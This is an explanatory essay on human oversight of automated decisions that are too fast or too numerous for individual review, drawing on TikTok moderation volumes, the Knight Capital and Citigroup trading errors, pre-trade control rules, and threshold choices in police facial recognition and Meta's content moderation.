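# Oversight of automated decisions made too fast or too often for case-by-case review

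## Why some automated decisions cannot be reviewed one by one

An automated decision is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving it at the time. Trading programs, for example, buy and sell shares. Protective relays measure the current on a power line and disconnect the line when they detect a fault. Social networks use classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as permitted and prohibited, to take down videos and comments. People are still responsible for the results, and the most obvious way for them to keep control is per-decision review, in which a person examines an individual decision, before or after it takes effect, and can overturn it.

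Much regulation assumes that someone can review each decision. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that must check growing amounts of AI-written material, Naito (2026) argues that oversight rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act assume reviewers have enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve. That capacity does not exist for many automated systems. The alternative is system-level oversight, in which people control a system's rules, limits, performance and operation and leave individual decisions to it.

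Case-by-case review can fail because decisions are made too fast or because there are too many of them. The two problems often occur together, but an organisation with enough money can solve only the second by hiring more reviewers.

### Speed

A person waiting to press a button when a light comes on takes roughly a quarter of a second to react. An electronic exchange can accept an order and match it with another in well under a thousandth of a second, and a relay typically detects an electrical fault within a few hundredths. These figures are approximate, but the gap is so wide that exact values would not change the conclusion. A program that sends one order every millisecond will have sent about 250 before the trader watching it can press a button. Reviewing an order takes much longer. If a trader needs half a minute to understand an order and judge whether it makes sense, the program sends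 30,000 more in that time.

A relay cannot wait for a person to review its decision, because the fault current does its damage during the wait. A trading program could wait, but it would then be dealing on stale information, so the obstacle exists partly because somebody chose to trade at that speed. Once a firm has made that choice, though, a person cannot review a single order before it takes effect, and by the time of any later review the trade already binds another party.

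In content moderation, the main obstacle to case-by-case review is the number of decisions, and time is less of a constraint. A post that stays up for an extra minute does some harm, depending on who sees it, but a reviewer can still remove it, and can restore a post that the software took down by mistake.

### Volume

The number of reviewers that an organisation needs is the number of decisions, times the time one review takes, divided by the time one reviewer works:

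reviewers = decisions × time per review ÷ working time per reviewer

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports that eight large social networks filed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported 258.69 million own-initiative actions in the EU, which are restrictions it imposed under its own terms and conditions without a notice from outside. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each action and worked 800 hours in the half-year, after leave, training and breaks, reviewing them all would take about 2.16 million hours, or the work of about 2,700 people.

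That is a large staff, but TikTok already has a larger one. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reported that TikTok had 6,354 human moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year. The overall reduction of about 2,600 people is almost as many as checking every action would require by this calculation. Such checking would be expensive, and the current moderators have other work, but a company of TikTok's size could choose to pay for it.

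The estimate is rough because the number of decisions and the time needed to review each one are both uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues found that the EU's public database, to which platforms must send a record of each action, holds only 169.18 million TikTok actions of the same type for the same period. With that count, the staff needed would fall to about 1,800. The 30 seconds per item is an assumption, and probably a low one for anything that needs context or translation. At two minutes per item, the staff needed would rise from 2,700 to almost 11,000.

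### What a check of the system's actions cannot find

Reviewing all 258.69 million actions would still miss false negatives, which are cases where a classifier should have acted but did not. The review could find only false positives, where the classifier acted when it should not have. The table gives hypothetical counts for 100,000 posts.

| | Post breaks the rules | Post is within the rules | Total |
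|---|---|---|---|
| System removes the post | 360 | 40 (false positives) | 400 |
| System leaves the post up | 140 (false negatives) | 99,460 | 99,600 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Three ratios describe the table.

- The base rate is the share of all cases that truly need action: 500 of 100,000, or 0.5%.
- Precision is the share of the system's actions that were correct: 360 of 400, or 90%.
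- Recall is the share of cases needing action on which the system acted: 360 of 500, or 72%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 99.8% here. It is a poor guide when the base rate is low, since a system that never removed anything would score 99.5% on the same posts. The base rate also affects precision. If only 50 of the 100,000 posts broke the rules, and the classifier treated each kind of post as before, it would catch 36 of them and still remove about 40 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 90% to about 47%.

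A reviewer who checks the 400 removals will find the 40 false positives and can calculate the precision. (At the 97.6% precision that TikTok reported for its automated decisions, 258.69 million actions would include about 6 million mistakes.) But the reviewer won't find the 140 violations still on the site, because they are among the 99,600 posts that the system left up, about one in every 711. User reports will identify some of them, and a random sample of those posts can estimate how many there are, but finding them all requires reviewing all 99,600 posts.

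Users published more than 42.2 billion TikTok videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, and TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*, a press report on the company's enforcement figures. At the same 30 seconds per video, and with 400 working hours per reviewer per quarter, checking the removals would take about 3,900 people, while checking all the videos would take about 880,000. In a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons, TikTok (2026) put its 2025 spending on trust and safety at $2 billion. Even if all of that went to reviewers, 880,000 of them would get less than $2,300 each for the year.

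The opinion piece *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) makes a common argument against human review. It holds that reviewers can neither keep up with automated systems nor make up for the problems those systems miss. Clyde adds that if there were enough people to review every decision properly, they could make the decisions themselves and automation would be unnecessary. The point about missed problems holds, as the 880,000 show, but the conclusion that automation would be unnecessary does not seem to follow. TikTok's software goes through 42.2 billion videos and removes 188 million, fewer than one in 200. People could conceivably check those removals, but they could not go through all the videos themselves.

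### Why cheaper review does not settle the matter

An organisation that cannot pay for enough reviewers will look for ways to make each review quicker, such as better screens, summaries or software that highlights doubtful passages. Naito describes the limits of this with a simple formula for supervisory load, W = V × L, where V is the number of items that need review in a period and L is the reviewer time each item takes at the required depth. Proper review is possible only while W is no greater than C, the reviewer time available. Above that point, either some items get no review or each gets a thinner one. Thinner reviews are harder to notice because every item is still recorded as reviewed. Naito cites research on patent examiners which found that after promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were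 less often valid.

Now let the load grow at a steady yearly rate g while capacity stays fixed. Load reaches capacity after

t = ln(C ÷ W₀) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years, where W₀ is the load at the start. Halving the effort per item has the same effect as doubling capacity, and either one adds ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth that is 2.6 years. Even a permanent cut of 95% in the load adds only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more. Going from 30% to 15% a year multiplies whatever time remains by almost 1.9, and stopping the growth altogether removes the deadline.

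How long faster reviews could keep up with TikTok's growth depends on whether people check only removals or every video. TikTok's letter to the House of Commons committee lists 153.1 million removals worldwide in the last quarter of 2024 and 175.3 million a year later, a rise of about 15%. These were 0.7% and 0.5% of all published videos, which implies that the total grew from roughly 22 billion to roughly 35 billion. Because the percentages are rounded, the true growth could be anywhere between about 35% and 90%. If those rates continued, halving the time per review would let the same staff keep up for about five years if they checked only removals, but for only one to two years if they checked every video.

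This conclusion is tentative. Naito describes the limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis and wrote about patent offices, courts and scientific peer review, where outsiders can submit as much as they like and a named person must answer for each result. A platform's growth need not stay constant for a decade. The shortage would never come if better tools raised review capacity by a larger percentage each year than volume grew. Naito expects AI assistance to speed reviewers up by only a bounded factor. That is plausible when a person still has to read each item, but nobody has measured it for moderation. Handing the review to a second program would escape the limit, but people would then have to establish whether that program can be trusted, which would again leave them with a stream of automated decisions too long to read.

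### Where people can still act

If people cannot examine each decision, they can still intervene at other points: before the decisions, while the system is making them, and afterwards.

People can take as long as they need to choose a system's settings before it runs. A trading firm can cap the size of each order its program sends, engineers choose the current at which a relay trips, and a platform chooses the threshold score at or above which its classifier acts. A single setting then governs millions of decisions without slowing the software down. Choosing settings in advance is therefore the main form of control where decisions are too fast to review. Its weakness is that people have to foresee the conditions in which the settings will apply.

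A person is too slow to catch a single order while a trading system is running, but may be quick enough to stop a run of them. A faulty program can go on trading for minutes, and somebody who notices after two minutes can halt it and prevent further losses. An automatic rule written in advance can halt it sooner. Where volume is the obstacle, the system can send selected cases to a human reviewer and decide the rest itself. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, which leaves about 6 million in which a person had some part. Selecting cases keeps the work within a budget, but Clyde points out that the software then determines which posts look suspicious and which of those a moderator ever sees. Reviewers can still be overwhelmed if too many cases reach them, including cases that software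 agents generate.

After a system has acted, people can check a random sample of its decisions to estimate how many were wrong, watch its rates of action and error for sudden changes, and use its records to work out what happened. People affected by a decision can also challenge it. According to the European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. Appeals help catch false positives, because a user who lost a post has a reason to complain, but they are much less effective at catching false negatives, because a user whose harmful post stayed up will not appeal.

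How much a later check can repair depends on what the decision did. A platform can put a video back, although the video may have lost its first-day audience. A trading firm usually cannot take back an order that another party has filled, and a utility cannot undo a blackout. In those cases, a later check is useful for changing what happens next. If a firm discovers from its records that its order limit was too loose, it has already lost the money, but it can tighten the limit before the market opens the next morning.

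## Limits set before a system acts in algorithmic trading

Under the EU financial markets law MiFID II, algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides details of an order, such as when to send it, at what price and for how many shares, with little or no human involvement. This definition can cover any trading in which a program determines more than where to send an order or how to process a completed trade, according to Regulation Tomorrow's legal news item *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026).

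Firms and exchanges limit these orders through pre-trade controls, automatic checks that block an order outside set limits before it reaches the market.

### The checks between the program and the exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 50,000 shares of a company whose price is $20. An order of that size could push the price up if it arrived all at once, so the broker's program splits the "parent" order into "child" orders of perhaps 200 shares each and sends them over the day. Each child order must pass several checks. The limits below are invented, but EU and UK law requires these kinds of checks under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a set of technical standards usually called RTS 6.

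- A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the market. With a 5% collar, the program cannot bid more than $21.
- A maximum order value and a maximum order volume block orders that are unusually large in money or in number of shares. With caps of $100,000 and 10,000 shares, a child order worth $4,000 passes easily, but a slip that turned 200 shares into 200,000 would breach both. Firms need the two caps because share prices differ so much: $100,000 buys a million shares at ten cents each.
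- A message limit caps how many new orders, changes and cancellations the program can send to an exchange.
- A credit or capital limit caps total exposure, which the firm can measure for one client, one trader, one desk or the whole company. Orders count towards it as soon as the firm sends them, before anybody has filled them.

Price and size checks look at orders one at a time, so a faulty program can pass them all and still build up an enormous position:

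largest possible exposure = maximum order value × orders per second × seconds until something stops the program

If the program in the example sent 50 orders a second at the $100,000 cap, and a person needed a minute to stop it, the exposure could reach $300 million. A credit limit of $5 million would block further orders after one second. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts off automatically, and only a designated member of staff can switch it back on.

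The trading firm sets its own limits. When a client trades through a broker's connection to the exchange, the client's orders must also pass through the broker's controls, which only the broker may set or change. Exchanges then apply their own price collars and size limits, as the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires in the UK.

If an order breaches a limit, the system blocks or cancels it. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order anyway, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk management staff must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, so a trader should not be able to override the block alone.

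### What the rules demand of firms

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, codified as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for a customer or the broker itself. Brokers must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The release that introduced the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer cannot loosen the financial limits on its own trading. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

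Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm before the firm uses it. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Every year, the firm must assess its own controls and test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

It also requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. A system sending one order per millisecond could send 5,000 orders before the alert appeared.

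Neither set of rules gives a number for the main limits. The American rule requires "appropriate" thresholds, and RTS 6 requires firms to consider factors such as their capital, strategy and experience. A firm can therefore have every required control and still set limits so loose that they stop almost no orders.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. It lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that split parent orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. The SEC described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

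The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, which reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation.

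On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without registering that the parent orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

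A cap on order size would not have helped, because the trades averaged about 100 shares, an ordinary size. Knight had a price collar of 9.5%, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had. Even if it had covered them, it would have let through any order near the current price. The fault was visible only in the total, and Knight had no automatic check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

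Knight had a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unexplained shares accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million for each second of the incident. At that pace, a connected limit would have begun blocking orders within about a second.

Knight depended on staff to notice problems. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but the monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when volumes were high and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

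Technicians then tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to run on those too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a failing system from the market.

A second technician checking the installation could also have prevented the accident at little cost, as the SEC pointed out. But a firm cannot count on catching every such mistake beforehand, and a capital limit that works doesn't depend on knowing what the mistake is. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Similarly, staff conducting its compliance reviews listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen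 if the router failed.

The SEC (2013) described its case against Knight as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, and its trading loss was almost 40 times that amount.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had many more checks between its traders and the market, but a mistaken order still got through. Its two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined it a combined £61.6 million. This account draws on each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

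A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked a figure for the basket's total value, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The screen therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

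The order-entry system had two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it. A soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. The mistaken basket set off 711 alerts, 65 from hard blocks and 646 from soft ones. The system listed them in one window that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose the override.

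The FCA traced what happened to each part of the basket. The values are rounded.

| | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

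The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket's value whether or not anyone read the alerts, while the 646 soft warnings removed none of it. Another window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" on that too.

Warnings are useful because some unusual orders are genuine and a person may know why. But a soft block relies on the person who has just made a mistake to notice it, and traders who see many harmless warnings may learn to dismiss them. Citigroup's design made this worse by mixing serious and minor alerts in one list. The data failure that had misled the trader also affected the most useful warning, the soft block on the basket's total value, which went off but showed only that the value could not be found.

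A Citigroup trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9:07 a.m. and cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after entering it. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The trading program had been releasing the orders in small slices over the day, which kept the total down. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% during the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

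The monitoring staff did not catch it. The system generated 284 alerts about the orders' size within seconds of their arrival, but the usual team was on leave and the team covering for it took no action. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. RTS 6 can require a firm to produce an alert within five seconds, but in this case staff did not respond quickly even though the alerts were prompt.

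According to the FCA, one more hard block would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk already had this block, an automatic limit on the total value of a basket, which was introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The firm did not install it in London until 11 days after the error.

### Limits that are too loose or too tight

Citigroup's hard limit in London for a single stock was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the whole basket that the trader meant to sell. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, so most of them passed. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. But if each of the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks had been just under the new limit, they could still have totaled about $73 billion, so Citigroup, like Knight, also needed a limit on the total.

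A tighter limit on the total can also block legitimate trades. The $58 million sale was one part of a hedge for a client trade that exposed the bank to more than $1 billion, so a basket limit of, say, $100 million might often have stopped legitimate baskets. The $4 billion limit leaves room for them, but a mistaken basket of $3 billion would pass it and trigger only a soft warning.

Blocking a good order can also lose money, particularly when the order is half of a pair. The PRA describes an incident at Citigroup in May 2018, when a client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, which should have left it with no exposure. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff saw only the rejected purchase at first. They split it in two and got orders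 for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no matching sale, and the purchase pushed up the price. The next morning the price fell back and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit may not have been too tight, since Citigroup's software could have checked the size beforehand and split both orders, a function the firm later added. But the case suggests that blocking an order isn't always safe, because a limit on one order can leave a firm more exposed if the software doesn't account for a second order that depends on the first.

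A limit can also become outdated. Citigroup's trading system suspended a stock order if the price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing more widely. This was probably reasonable, as the old setting could have interrupted a lot of normal trading. Nobody reviewed the new threshold when markets calmed down, and it was still in place in May 2022, when it suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. The FCA concluded that the 5% threshold would have suspended more. An expiry date on the emergency setting would have forced a review.

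### How firms manage their limits

According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators studied pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024 as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, the fall in prices that accompanied Citigroup's sales. In February 2026, ESMA published the resulting guidance for supervisors, which covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026). The guidance does not change the duties in RTS 6. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that it is non-binding and that firms need not explain departures from it.

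In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6 and the supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular points. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that failed them could not leave the firm. This is encouraging, but Knight's staff had also reviewed their controls and concluded that they complied, and the published review does not mention the FCA testing any firm's system with faulty orders.

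The better firms kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms, recording what each was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and in which markets. Some also listed the risk limits for each one. The inventory makes it easier to see which limits apply to an algorithm and whom to call when it goes wrong.

Firms also introduced new algorithms in stages. RTS 6 requires them, before they deploy an algorithm, to set limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of exchanges it uses. Some of the ten firms began with small pilot trades and examined the results closely before allowing more. Many repeated the full approval process when they took an established algorithm to a new market.

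Staging works only if the early trades use the parts that might fail. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that exposed the fault arrived only on 1 August, when the exchange's programme began. A pilot trade that morning might have missed the fault if it had gone through one of the seven good servers, so Knight would have needed to send one through every server.

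The weaknesses that the FCA's review found were mostly about responsibility. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned their pre-trade and post-trade controls. When nobody is responsible for a limit, it can easily go unreviewed, as Citigroup's 15% threshold did. Compliance staff at some firms had little oversight of the controls and a weak understanding of how they worked. They could confirm that a limit existed but would have struggled to tell a trading desk that it was too high.

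The FCA did not say how many firms had each problem, and ten firms are too few to represent the industry. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had used attestations with two of the ten firms. An attestation is a firm's formal assurance that it will put problems right. At the time of the reply, the FCA had made no further data requests since finishing the review.

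## Choosing the threshold at which a classifier acts

A trading limit applies to something software can measure exactly, such as the price of an order. Software can only estimate whether a comment is hostile or whether two photographs show the same person, so a classifier gives each case a score and compares the score with a threshold. A person can change that threshold in minutes.

Police in the UK use facial recognition software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits an image, such as a frame from a security camera, and the software returns the stored faces that most resemble it, leaving out any that score below the threshold. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test that the ministry commissioned.

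### Scores and the ROC curve

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results of that test. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914.

| Threshold | Person in database: search finds them | Person not in database: search returns somebody else |
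|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The middle column is recall. The right column is the false-positive rate, the share of cases needing no action in which the system acts anyway.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, with 100% recall and no false positives. Random scores would produce a diagonal line, on which every gain in recall brings an equal rise in the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right along the curve but doesn't change the curve.

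As the threshold is lowered, each gain in recall brings more false matches. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 1.6 more of every 100 people who are in the database, and returns a wrong person in 2.5 more of every 100 searches for people who are not. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds only 0.3 more people per 100 and returns a wrong person in 19.5 more searches per 100.

### The threshold that does the least harm

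Choosing a point on the curve requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. We write C_FP for the harm of acting wrongly and C_FN for the harm of wrongly failing to act. We also assume that the score is calibrated, which means it matches the real frequency of violations, so 70% of posts that score 0.7 break the rules.

If a platform removes a post with score p, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the post up, the expected harm is p × C_FN. Removing the post does less harm, or at least no more, when

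p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to a threshold of

t = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. Engineers face a similar choice between needless trips and missed faults when they set the current at which a relay trips.

The formula also applies in reverse, to a threshold already chosen. With a calibrated score, a threshold of t implies that a wrongful action is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a miss, whether or not the person who chose the threshold considered that ratio.

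Many scores are not probabilities. A face-match score of 0.8 measures how similar two faces are, not the chance that they belong to the same person. The National Physical Laboratory also warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. When a score is not a probability, whoever sets the threshold can add up the harm from the errors measured at each possible setting.

- If a miss and a wrong result are equally bad, 0.85 is the best of the five thresholds, with about 13 misses and 1 wrong result.
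- If a miss is ten times as bad, 0.80 is best, with 5 misses and about 14 wrong results.
- If a miss is a hundred times as bad, 0.70 is best, with 1 miss and 163 wrong results.

The test data are the same in all three cases. Measurement can narrow the choice of threshold, but somebody still has to decide how much missing a suspect matters compared with listing an innocent person as a possible match.

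### Why the base rate matters

The ROC curve leaves out how common the cases needing action are. As the earlier example of 100,000 posts suggested, precision depends heavily on this. With a base rate of b,

precision = recall × b ÷ (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If 1% of 100,000 posts break the rules, the classifier removes 900 of them and 990 harmless posts, so its precision is about 48%. If only 0.1% break the rules, it removes 90 of them and 999 harmless posts, and its precision falls to about 8%.

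A system can still be precise when the base rate is tiny, but it needs an extremely low false-positive rate. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the false-positive rate was 0.0003%. Those figures imply about 3.3 million scanned faces, of which only one in 1,600 or so led to a correct alert. (They do not reveal how many people on the watchlist walked past without one.)

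Essex Police (2026) cites a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. If the Metropolitan Police's system had only just met this requirement, most of its alerts would have been wrong, with about 3,300 false alerts alongside the 2,067 correct ones. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office said that it had set no threshold for an acceptable proportion of misidentifications.

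### Meta's change in October 2023

After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lowered the threshold at which its software suppressed "hostile speech" in the Palestinian market. The threshold fell from the usual 80% confidence to 25%, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by The Intercept (2023).

If those percentages were calibrated, wrongly hiding a comment counted as four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up under the old setting, and only a third as bad under the new one, a twelvefold change in the relative weight of the two errors. Three in four of the comments that scored just above 25% would have been harmless.

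The change might have been justified even if Meta cared as much about false positives as before. Hostile comments may have become more common, which would have made scores based on calmer times too low. But for a score of 25% to mean what 80% had meant before, the odds that a comment was hostile would have had to rise twelvefold, for example from 1% of comments to about 11%. Meta could have checked this by having people label a sample of comments that scored between 25% and 80%.

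The company also had reason to worry about false positives. An independent audit it commissioned had concluded in 2022 that one of its main policies was more likely to affect Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, partly because of errors.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said Meta intended the change to be temporary, but the company had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December. The conflict was still going on, so this was not necessarily the kind of neglect that left Citigroup's pandemic setting in place for two years.

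How much harm the lower threshold did is unclear. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship but cautioned that they were not necessarily representative. The cases came from more than 60 countries, so the Palestinian threshold is unlikely to explain them all. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital rights group, called the lower threshold one of the primary reasons for excessive moderation. The arithmetic makes that plausible, but confirming it would require counting the harmless comments that Meta hid only because of the change.

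### The police search threshold in 2024

The National Physical Laboratory sent the Home Office its first findings of possible bias in the police software in March 2024, and ministers learned of them that October, according to another written answer, the Home Office's *Police* (2026). The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, learned from these findings in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

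The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with results to 3,500. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the NPCC lowered the threshold again. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase. But *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press account of a later inspection in Biometric Update, says the NPCC told chief constables about the increase and reversed it in the same month, November 2024.

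One chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), according to a further ministerial answer (Home Office, *Police*, 25 March 2026). The Home Office issues no guidance on how to set it.

The evidence for raising the threshold came from a controlled test, while the evidence for lowering it was a fall in the number of results and complaints that the tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". But that fall includes both correct matches the police lost and wrong ones they were better off without.

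A rough calculation suggests that the second group could have been much larger. Suppose the software was as accurate on real searches as in the laboratory's test, and the higher threshold was no more than 0.9. The software would then have kept at least 92% of the correct matches. Only 14% of searches still returned anything, so at most about 15% could have had a correct match. For every 100 searches, the change would have lost roughly one correct match and removed about 41 wrong results.

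The real loss was probably greater, because the laboratory used good photographs. Police often start from poor ones, which can produce lower scores even when the match is correct. The forces' complaint may have been reasonable, but they needed a different number to support it. Trained staff could have produced one by reviewing a few hundred of the searches that had lost their results and counting the correct matches among them.

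The Home Office defends the lower setting by saying that the software only suggests candidates. A trained user and an investigator must both examine each one, and police must find other evidence before they act. This is a reasonable argument for a lower threshold if the checks work, because a wrong result does less harm when somebody catches it. But there is reason to doubt that they do. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the police inspectorate found some investigators did not know that a match required further inquiries. Only two forces had audited the correct number of searches.

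The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update, and forces could not clearly show that the searches improved their performance. The NPCC was therefore weighing the harm from bias against the benefit of the searches when nobody had measured either well.

Outsiders could not examine the decision at the time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only around the time of publication in December 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office did disclose that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database.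 In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

### What changing the threshold cannot fix

The police case is good evidence that choosing a threshold can be meaningful human control. One change to the threshold removed three quarters of the system's results, and another restored them. Case-by-case checking would not have worked as quickly. But changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for another, and some faults need a different remedy.

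Changing the threshold can't fix poor ranking. If a joke and a real threat both score 0.6, every threshold treats them alike. Only a better classifier, or more information about each case, can separate them. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm partly for this reason. Cognitec, which makes the current algorithm, claimed to Biometric Update that its newer versions are more accurate and much less biased than the one the police use.

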